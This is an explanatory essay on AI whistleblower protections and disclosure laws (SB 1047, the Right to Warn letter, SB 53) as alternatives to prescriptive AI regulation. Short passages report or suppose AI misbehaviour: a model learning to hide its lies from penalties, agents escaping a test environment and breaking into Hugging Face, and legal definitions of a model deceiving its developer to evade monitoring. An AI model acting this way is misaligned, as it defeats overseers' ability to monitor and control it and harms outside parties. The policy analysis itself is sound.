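# Public disclosure as an alternative to prescriptive AI risk regulation

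## What the proposal is and where it came from

Supporters of public disclosure argue that governments need not tell AI companies in detail how to manage risk if people inside those companies can warn the public quickly when a danger appears. The proposal concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It developed in the United States in 2024 from two disputes, one over what former OpenAI staff could say about the company and the other over a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers.

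### Rules and disclosure

A prescriptive rule legally requires someone to take a stated precaution, such as a test, an audit or an approval, before or while doing something risky. For example, US dairies must pasteurise the drinking milk they sell across state lines. Disclosure regulation makes information available and leaves others to act on it, without dictating precautions. Breakfast cereal manufacturers, for instance, must print the sugar content on the Nutrition Facts panel, but they may sell cereal with as much sugar as buyers will accept.

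Governments often combine disclosure with prescriptive rules. In *Disclosure and Simplification as Regulatory Tools*, a memo from the White House office that reviews federal regulations, Sunstein (2010) wrote that Congress sometimes turns to disclosure "instead of, or in addition to, mandates, subsidies, or bans". For AI, the contested question is whether disclosure should replace prescriptive rules. Sunstein also wrote that disclosure requirements usually aim to give people relevant facts when they make a decision, most often a purchase. AI risk fits this aim badly because a dangerous model could hurt people who never bought or used it. Information about the danger therefore has to reach people other than buyers, such as legislators, regulators or courts, and they have to be able to act on it.

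Specialists sometimes use "prescriptive" more narrowly. The National Academies' *Performance-Based Safety Regulation* applies the word to rules that make firms adopt specific means of reducing risk. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) distinguishes another type, which requires a firm to build its own system for finding and reducing its risks. The best-known American attempt to regulate frontier developers borrowed heavily from this second type, but it still required precautions, so it is prescriptive in the broad sense.

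### SB 1047

That attempt was SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024), which the state's legislature passed in August 2024. It applied mainly to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer would have chosen what went into the protocol, but it had to include a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and describe when the developer would shut the model down. Critical harm meant, for example, mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

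Before release, the developer would also have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill would have prohibited release. From 2026 the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and to report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. A violation that caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, a first violation could therefore have cost about $10 million.

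The bill also had substantial disclosure provisions. It would have required developers to publish redacted copies of the protocol and the audit report, and barred them from punishing employees for taking certain concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a threshold based on size would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public false comfort. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. These objections were compatible with compulsory precautions, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted." The veto is therefore weak evidence that California rejected prescriptive AI rules on principle.

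### Who speaks, and who listens

Disclosure regulation usually requires a company to publish documents such as a safety plan or test results. The company writes these documents, so readers get the company's own account. A warning is a report of a danger by an insider, meaning a current or former employee, a contractor or an outside evaluator with non-public knowledge of a developer's systems. Insiders can contradict the company's account or raise problems that no reporting form covers. They also take a personal risk that a company's compliance department does not.

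A warning can go to the company itself, through a manager, a hotline or the board, or to an authority, such as an attorney general or a regulator, which may keep it confidential. It can also go to the public, through a journalist or an online post, and only this is public disclosure. SB 1047 protected employees who went to the authorities but gave no comparable protection to those who went to the press. It did let the Attorney General publish a complaint, with redactions, when that served the public interest.

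### OpenAI's exit contracts

In the spring of 2024, most former OpenAI employees could not safely criticise the company in public because of two agreements in its exit paperwork. The non-disclosure agreement forbade them to share confidential information, and the non-disparagement agreement forbade criticism, even if it was true and revealed nothing secret. The paperwork also put at risk their vested equity, the ownership units in the company that they had already earned.

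Few outsiders knew of this until Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, describes what followed. On May 11 Kokotajlo confirmed online that he had turned it down and that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

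Six days later the news site Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), which reported that the agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity, and said the company was changing it.

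Altman also said he had not known about the clawback provisions. Documents leaked to Vox the following week made this harder to believe. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, some of the papers containing the provisions carried Altman's signature, and the company had given some departing employees just a week to decide. In a passage of the Vox story that Hasnain quotes, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that the provision dated from 2019.

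On May 23 OpenAI backed down, promising former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms (NBC Los Angeles 2024, from a CNBC report). It told CNBC that it would drop those terms from its standard exit paperwork and release former staff from them, except where the company and the employee had each agreed not to criticise the other.

OpenAI backed down less than a week after the first Vox story, without any regulator stepping in. That is an encouraging precedent for people who think exposure can discipline a company, but it is an easy case. OpenAI gave up little, and the documents were clear evidence. Even so, the arrangement had lasted about five years, because it stopped the people who knew of it from talking. OpenAI may well be right that it never took back anyone's equity, but it hardly needed to, since most departing employees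 signed. It also left the non-disclosure agreements in place. Kokotajlo, who had signed nothing when he left, still owed OpenAI confidentiality under the papers he had signed when he joined.

### The Right to Warn letter

The Vox story led the Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig to represent Kokotajlo's group without charge. On June 4, 2024, the group published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that frontier developers know a great deal about the capabilities and risks of their systems, but have only weak duties to share this knowledge with governments and none to share it with anyone else. Until that changed, they wrote, current and former employees of these companies were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Thirteen people signed, eleven with ties to OpenAI and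 two with ties to Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

They asked companies to accept four principles. Under the first, which dealt with the exit contracts, no agreement may forbid criticism over risk, and no company may punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. Such interference is one form of retaliation, which means any punishment for making a report, such as dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or a lawsuit.

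The second principle called for a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees could raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, gave a hotline to a single board member as an example of a bad process, because that member could identify the caller and suppress an embarrassing complaint. Saunders wanted each report to reach people outside the company at the same time as those inside.

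Under the third, companies would support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with anyone, including the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Saunders distinguished trade secrets, technical knowledge that would help a rival copy a system, from the much larger body of material that companies mark confidential. For example, if managers said in meetings that they did not care whether their system made fair decisions, that would be confidential, but repeating it outside would reveal nothing about how the technology works.

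The fourth principle, which went furthest, was that companies would not retaliate against someone who publicly shared confidential information about a risk "after other processes have failed". The signatories agreed that insiders should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but said they should remain free to go to the public until then. A company can therefore narrow that freedom by creating a process that works. The letter leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate, or when it has failed. Saunders suggested that a process has failed if company policy allows 30 days for a reply and none comes, and that the employee could then talk to a reporter while revealing as little as possible. It is also unclear how the third and fourth principles fit together, since the third seems to allow immediate public criticism that exposes no trade secrets, while under the fourth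 insiders raise concerns internally first. Saunders conceded that these were principles, not laws, and that anyone putting them into practice would have to work out the details.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI. He objected that safety work depends on colleagues trusting one another to keep confidences, and TIME reported that he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". His objection has some force against the fourth principle but very little against the first, which covers no confidential information. Hammond, in *The Open Letter*, made the opposite complaint, that the signatories dwelt on contracts when they should have told people about actual dangers. He was right that the letter names no specific hazard in any company's systems, but several signatories still owed their former employers confidentiality, and that was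 the problem they were writing about.

### Why whistleblower law did not help

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish people for making certain reports and give a remedy to those who are punished. The signatories objected that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal. In finance, an employee who reports a violation has federal protection and may collect a share of the fine. Kokotajlo told TIME that this did not carry over to AI because developers had hardly any rules to violate.

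Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods OpenAI's security was loose enough that he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Any government would want to know about such a serious weakness, but an engineer who reported it at the time would quite possibly not have been reporting an offence. SB 1047 would have made reasonable protection against theft a legal duty, so a report of lax security would have been a report of a violation.

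Ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report violations of rules. Replacing rules with warnings would therefore leave insiders with less to report under legal protection, so the law would have to protect reports of danger even when no rule had been broken. SB 1047 would also have done this by covering an employee with reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law", but the governor vetoed the bill. Lawmakers have since returned to the problem in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and in a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

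Existing law offered a way to challenge the contracts. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, that the company's non-disclosure agreements illegally kept staff from talking to regulators. According to AIWI, it is not publicly known whether the commission acted. Even a fully successful complaint would have only lifted the restrictions on staff, without making the underlying dangers illegal.

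### From a right to warn to an alternative

The people behind the letter generally did not propose warnings as a substitute for regulation. Lessig called for more direct government regulation of AI companies (Berkman Klein Center, 2024). Saunders asked the Senate for whistleblower protection, mandatory third-party testing and an independent oversight body.

In October 2024, about two weeks after the veto, Kokotajlo published a version that could work without such rules. He wrote it with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047 while Kokotajlo supported it. Their essay, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), proposed that developers tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and publish their safety cases, which are their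 arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe. It also suggested using the vetoed bill's whistleblower clauses as a starting point for protecting insiders. Scientists and the public would read and criticize the safety cases, but no regulator would have to approve them.

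## The argument for replacing rules with warnings, step by step

Ball and Kokotajlo left regulatory approval out of their proposal, but they did not claim that disclosure makes rules unnecessary. Anyone who does want to claim that needs an argument roughly like this:

1. Insiders see dangers before anyone else does.
2. Rules written now will be wrong, or will soon be out of date.
3. Protecting insiders who speak up costs companies almost nothing.
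4. Once the public knows about a danger, companies and governments act on it.
5. Therefore governments do not need detailed rules about AI risk.

Different writers have defended different premises, and most of them reject the conclusion.

### The premises

Frontier AI research happens mostly inside a few companies, and Ball and Kokotajlo complained in their Foundation for American Innovation essay that those companies now rarely publish it. Bullock and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that often only the people who helped create a model will have the information and expertise to identify its risks.

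Kokotajlo gave an example in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a podcast interview from late 2024. Researchers discover that their model is sometimes dishonest, and someone suggests penalising it for every lie they catch until they stop catching any. That might make the model honest, or just better at hiding its lies. The company already uses the model for most of its research, so stopping would mean falling behind. Kokotajlo did not want a few people with large conflicts of interest to make that decision in secret. Outsiders would probably not know that there was a decision to make.

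Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that the people who create an AI system may at first be unaware of some of its capabilities. Insiders will usually know about a capability before outsiders do, but sometimes nobody will know about it.

The complaint about rules is partly that they change more slowly than AI does. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argued that rigid government standards would backfire because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. Winter and Bullock use SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold as an example. In January 2025, a few months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, California would have needed another statute to change the threshold.

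Winter and Bullock would let an agency decide which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can amend a statute. They do not conclude that California should have had no rule. Their example is a good reason to avoid fixed numbers, but a much weaker reason to avoid requirements such as a duty to protect models from theft, which would still make sense after the models had changed.

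Ball went further. He doubted that anyone could write useful rules for the next few years, and thought any rule was very likely to worsen the problem it was meant to fix. He expected a government agency to worry about the wrong things and produce a very polite AI that might still kill everyone. He later told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was getting locked into a bad arrangement. Taken literally, his objection would also count against the transparency rules he was proposing. He had considered whether those rules might push companies towards particular kinds of research, and judged the effect too small to worry about.

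The claim about cost comes mainly from Bullock and Arnold, who wrote in support of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. They point out that the bill would only bar a company from punishing people who lawfully reported a danger. The company could still release its products and would not have to follow any particular safety practice. Winter and Bullock concede that there would be some cost, because disgruntled former employees might bring frivolous lawsuits.

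These estimates assume that the warning stays confidential. The bill would protect reports to government officials and within the company, but Bullock and Arnold expect it would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. They call the limit sensible because a very broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. Ball and Kokotajlo agreed that the law should not protect people who publish a company's intellectual property. Ball thought insiders often could not prove their claims without revealing some of that property, so he wanted them to report privately to an agency.

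This is a problem for the argument. A ban on retaliation places little burden on companies, but it covers confidential reports, and public pressure depends on the public finding out. An agency could publish what it learns, or the law could make companies publish more themselves, but that would burden companies more than a ban on retaliation does.

Kokotajlo imagined publicity working through a cycle. The public worries about some danger, the company's PR team asks the researchers for an answer, and the company publishes what they write. Outside scientists can then criticise it, and no official has to decide whether it is good enough. This seems plausible while an answer takes a few days to write. Kokotajlo expected companies to face harder choices later, such as between a model whose reasoning they can monitor and an equally capable one that needs a third of the computing power. With that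 much money at stake, a company might prefer to accept the bad press.

Another step is missing before the conclusion. For a warning to make the government act, officials need a legal power, such as the power to halt a release, and legislators have to create it beforehand. Publicity can work without that power only where companies give way on their own, as OpenAI did over its exit contracts.

### What has to go right

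A warning can replace a rule only if someone notices the danger, reports it, is believed, and persuades someone with the power to act, all before the harm occurs, and each of these steps can fail separately.

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company whose new model beats its competitors. In a routine safety evaluation, the company finds that users could get the model to plan and carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee then confidentially reports the real results to a government agency.

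In this story, the evaluators have noticed the danger and one of them has reported it. The agency still needs someone who can interpret the results and tell a serious finding from a workplace dispute. It also needs a way to stop the release before the model goes out. Bullock and Arnold tell the story to show why the employee needs protection, since it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law. That uncertainty is also a problem for the agency, because if the company has done nothing illegal, the agency may have no grounds to stop the release, however well the law protects the employee.

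Even a small chance of failure at each step makes the whole chain much less likely to succeed. As a hypothetical example, if each of the five steps has a 90 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole chain has about a 59 percent chance. If each step has an 80 percent chance, the chain has about a 33 percent chance.

Having several insiders helps with the early steps. If five people know of a danger and each has an independent 30 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 83 percent. The real chance is probably lower, because they share an employer and whatever deters one of them from reporting probably deters the others. Extra witnesses may also make a report more credible, but they don't give an agency any new powers.

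Rules can fail at several points too. A regulator has to require the right test, the company has to run it honestly, and someone has to check that it did. But a compulsory test doesn't depend on an employee being willing to risk a career. A rule and a warning may therefore fail on different occasions, which is a reason to have both.

### Who argues for full replacement

Few named advocates claim that warnings could replace rules altogether. Winter and Bullock mention libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer, who want the government to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Their argument is for fewer new rules and does not depend on insiders.

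Ball came closest in the late 2024 interview. He said that AI should probably be "largely self governed" for the next couple of years, and that whistleblower protections were how the government could enforce transparency laws without audits or investigations. The four measures in his essay with Kokotajlo fit this plan:

- A developer's own safety plan would define which new capabilities were major enough to announce. The developer would not have to explain how it had achieved them, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
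- Published goals and principles would let users tell a fault from intended behaviour.
- Developers could redact their safety cases before publishing them. Kokotajlo thought that a single paragraph would have been enough for GPT-4, which was too dumb to take over the world, and that the documents should grow as the models improved.
- With whistleblower protection, an employee whose company ignored its published safety plan could take the evidence to the government.

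The first three measures give outsiders something to compare with a company's conduct, but only insiders can see most of that conduct. Kokotajlo said that the people responsible for an early release of GPT-4 in India had violated a safety-board procedure they had set up themselves, and had told nobody. The release hurt no one, but a published plan would not reveal this kind of lapse.

Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, asked whether companies would respond by getting rid of likely whistleblowers. Ball admitted that this was a harder problem. He guessed that about 250 people really mattered at these companies, and he was betting that many of them had integrity and were indispensable to their employers. Kokotajlo thought that the protections might work as intended, but that companies might also push likely whistleblowers out or exclude them from important decisions. He called the protections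 "definitely not a total solution" and wanted stronger regulation as well.

Labenz also worried that a company might stop writing down principles for its models and instead train them to maximise users' ratings, which would leave insiders with no published commitment to enforce. Ball thought this unlikely, because getting a model to behave as intended is central to the product.

Even Ball did not rely on warnings alone. He wanted to keep most government rules out for a few years, and he expected insiders to fill only part of the gap. In the same interview, he also hoped that private organisations would evaluate models and that some new institution might do for AI what insurance had done for shipping.

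### Disclosure as a first step

Kokotajlo supported the same four measures for a different reason. He said that if the government mandated only one thing, it should be transparency, because an informed public could later design weightier regulation more competently.

Anthropic took a similar position in July 2025. It expected agreement on safety standards to take months or years, and called for "interim steps". Its framework would apply only to the largest developers, perhaps those with annual revenue of around $100 million or yearly research or capital spending of around $1 billion. They would have to write a plan for assessing and reducing unreasonable risks, publish it with redactions, and certify that they were following it. When they released a model, they would also publish a summary of their tests and results.

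Anthropic wanted to make it illegal for a company to lie about whether it was following its plan, rather than create a new whistleblower law. Existing whistleblower law would then apply to an employee who exposed such a lie, because the employee would be reporting a violation. This solves only part of the problem that the Right to Warn signatories had complained about. If a company writes a weak plan and follows it, an employee who sees a danger has no lie to report. Grassley's bill would protect that employee if the danger was substantial and specific.

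Winter and Bullock make the most developed case for disclosure as a first step, as part of an approach they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid overregulating for now while building the knowledge, staff and legal authority to regulate well later. The case rests on four assumptions, which LawAI (2026) set out when it announced the essay. The first is that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to handle its risks. The third is that a technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that governments will take years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology arrives to start.

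Whistleblower protections appear early in this plan. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) puts them "at the top of the list", together with reporting and transparency requirements, among measures that improve security without much harm to innovation. Winter and Bullock want companies to publish information that academics and other outsiders can study, but to report sensitive details only to an agency. They cite a proposed federal rule, since abandoned, as an example of a light reporting duty. It would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. Independent audits would come next. Winter and Bullock also want governments to spend heavily on preparation, and think that even a 5 percent chance of doing some good would justify the money.

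Winter and Bullock's assumptions count against replacing rules entirely with warnings. If oversight is inevitable and takes years to build, a government that relied on warnings and built nothing would be unprepared when a serious warning came. Winter and Bullock also doubt that private arrangements would be enough on their own. A group of AI companies might write better safety standards than any government could, but it could not force a company to follow them.

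It is hard to decide when to stop waiting. Winter and Bullock want regulation once the need is clear, and suggest that legislators could write rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. That would help, but legislators would still have to choose the event, and people who disagree about the danger will disagree about that too. Someone who wants strict rules today has reason to suspect that they will never come. Bullock answers that such a person should still prefer preparation to the status quo, which is probably right but doesn't settle when to regulate.

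### Warnings as one part of a system

The Right to Warn letter presented employees as a safeguard "so long as there is no effective government oversight" of the companies. Lessig, the signatories' lawyer, and Saunders, a signatory, wanted that oversight as well. Saunders told the Senate that outside testing should continue after a model's release.

Bullock and Arnold also see warnings as one source of information among several, alongside safety evaluations, audits and incident reports. They expect insiders to remain useful however good the other sources become. They cite the Securities and Exchange Commission, which since 2012 has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers, or about $5 million each. The commission already had extensive rules and investigative powers, and insiders still told it things it did not know. This is good evidence that warnings add something to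 rules, but it cannot show that warnings work without rules, because the commission was paying for help in enforcing its existing ones.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors with extensive access to a company's non-public information, as auditors in more established industries have. These auditors would not have to wait for an employee to come forward, though employees may still know where an auditor should look.

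### Alexander's objection

Poppy Alexander, a lawyer whose clients include the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, argued against replacing rules entirely with warnings in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025). Alexander called this approach "protection-as-regulation" and traced it to the pandemic, when the law could not keep up with the emergency and Colorado responded by protecting workers who raised safety concerns. Alexander said lawmakers were now doing the same for AI.

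Alexander's main objection to replacing rules with warnings was that it made individuals wholly responsible for raising the alarm. Investors had put more than $100 billion into building AI products as fast as possible, and a few employees would be the only obstacle. Alexander thought this was at least unfair and potentially dangerous. Alexander also worried that asking individuals to speak up might reduce the pressure on lawmakers to regulate the technology itself. Alexander supported whistleblower protections, and had testified for an unsuccessful Colorado bill to create them, but wanted clear regulation as well.

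The best reply is that whistleblower protections were more likely to pass than stronger rules. Bullock and Arnold, writing the same month, saw little chance that the United States would soon require audits or incident reports, whereas whistleblower protections had support in both parties. If the realistic alternative was nothing, refusing the protections would only have left insiders more exposed. Disclosure laws can also reduce the burden on individuals. Under Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal, the company publishes its plan and scientists look for mistakes, so an employee may only need to report that the company is not doing what it promised.

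California's SB 53, passed three months later, is relevant to the political worry. It protects whistleblowers and also requires developers to publish their safety plans, so protecting insiders did not stop legislators there from putting duties on companies. Most of those duties concerned transparency, though, so the law is little evidence of whether stricter rules would have passed.

This reply is a good argument for protecting whistleblowers, but it does not justify replacing all rules with warnings. Someone still has to check the published plans, and if only employees can do that, they bear the burden that Alexander described.

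### Where the authors stand in late 2026

Ball no longer thinks that published plans and whistleblowers are enough. He explained why in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in June 2026, shortly before joining OpenAI. California, New York and Illinois had by then passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Ball called this "an okay start" but asked how anyone would know whether the companies were following their frameworks, especially once they were using powerful unreleased models to build the next ones. His answer in 2024 had been whistleblowers, but he now wanted independent experts, licensed by the government, to audit the companies.

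The auditors would be private because Ball thought government pay and procurement rules would keep out the experts and computing power they needed. The government could make certification compulsory for the largest companies, or reward it with protection from some lawsuits. At first, the auditors would mostly check whether each company was following its own plan. Ball accepted that this was open to legitimate criticism, but answered that nobody yet knew how to write an excellent safety standard and that the companies were best placed to try.

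This is less of a reversal than it looks, since Ball had already hoped for private evaluators in 2024. His view changed partly because of the government's actions. That June, the Trump administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's latest model, Fable, over security fears, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission for a release. The government had intervened even without formal rules, and he now thought clear rules would be better.

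In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious containment failures that summer. At an August event reported by LawAI, Arnold said voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient". Arnold wanted mandatory incident reporting, with the power to investigate, and more information about how companies use models internally. A year earlier, Arnold and Bullock had thought such requirements were unlikely to pass soon.

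OpenAI has moved in the same direction, at least in its public statements. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, written after the breach, asks governments to require security measures and support independent assessments of frontier developers. But in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, from September 2026, New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills that would mandate audits in Massachusetts and other states.

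Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company did not yet have formal rules for telling the public about serious incidents, but that he wanted it to adopt them.

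## Choosing what insiders may report: the laws and bills so far

In the United States, whether the law protects an insider who reports a danger depends on where they work, whether they are an employee or a contractor, and often whether the danger is illegal. No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains, although separate laws cover industries such as railways and food processing. California filled part of this gap for AI with SB 53 in September 2025. A broader federal bill has been before Congress since May 2025.

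### What a drafter has to decide

The most important choice is which dangers an insider may report. The cautious option is to protect only reports of broken laws, but few laws apply to frontier developers. Drafters can instead protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger", the test that Congress chose for federal employees in the Whistleblower Protection Act. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that this test is decades old and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. Another option is to set a minimum number of deaths or dollars of damage. An insider can rarely calculate how many people a new kind of model might kill, so this threshold is less precise than it looks.

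The drafter also has to decide how sure the insider must be. Most of the laws below require a reasonable belief, meaning one that a sensible person with the same information could hold, even if it later proves wrong. Illinois requires only good faith, so an employee who honestly misread a test result would have a better chance of protection there. Even with a lenient standard of belief, a high threshold of danger can still exclude some employees. If a law covers only risks to more than 50 people, an employee who has good reason to think a model is dangerous but doesn't know how many people it could hurt may not qualify.

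Lawmakers must also decide who gets protection. Frontier developers often hire contractors to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses), and they let outside organisations run safety tests. A law that covers only employees does not protect these people, even if they found the problem.

Trade secrets are part of the reason for limiting who may receive a report. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This exception may not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, so a law that protects such reports should also address trade secrets. SB 53 and the federal bill both list managers and authorities as recipients and leave out the press.

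The last choice is the remedy for retaliation. A law can give people their jobs back, award them damages or fine the company. It can also make the company prove that it had another reason for a dismissal, which matters because an employer can nearly always find one. LawAI would add a clause that prevents employees from signing these rights away. Without one, a broad non-disclosure agreement could keep employees quiet even if a court would refuse to enforce it, since few want to be the first to challenge it.

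### State laws that cover every industry

Most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so LawAI considers section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing protection for their staff. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of federal, state or local law. They can report to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Section 1102.5 does not protect contractors or anyone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

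New York's whistleblower statute uses a "substantial and specific danger" test, which a risk of significant harm to a single person can meet, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The San Francisco Public Press reported that New York relied on this older statute to protect insiders when it adopted its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety".

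Either of these statutes would protect an AI researcher better than section 1102.5 does. But they cover employment in New York and Illinois, so a researcher in San Francisco generally cannot rely on them.

### What SB 53 requires companies to report

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 1047 used the same figure but also had a cost threshold. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most of the duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so an insider may know better than the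 public whether the law applies.

A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company decides what to promise on each topic. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

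Any frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years.

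SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. If a large developer breaks this rule, ignores its own framework, or fails to publish or report what the law requires, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers.

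All frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which might be the police. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury.
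- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Only deception can count as an incident before anyone has suffered harm. A company would not have to report the theft of a model's weights as an incident unless the thieves had used them to hurt someone. The 24-hour deadline therefore gives little early warning, because it mostly applies when some harm has already happened and more may follow.

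The definition of catastrophic risk matters for both companies and employees. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
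- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very large dangers. A cyberattack that a human directs does not qualify, however much damage the model helps cause, and neither does a model's help with conventional explosives. LawAI worries about the single-incident rule, because a model might contribute to hundreds of deaths at different times and through different channels without contributing to 50 in any one incident. The definition also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government and information already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model.

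SB 53 has a procedure for keeping its thresholds up to date. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, though the Legislature would have to make any change. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Which insiders SB 53 protects

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but the company need not have broken any law. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix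 the problem.

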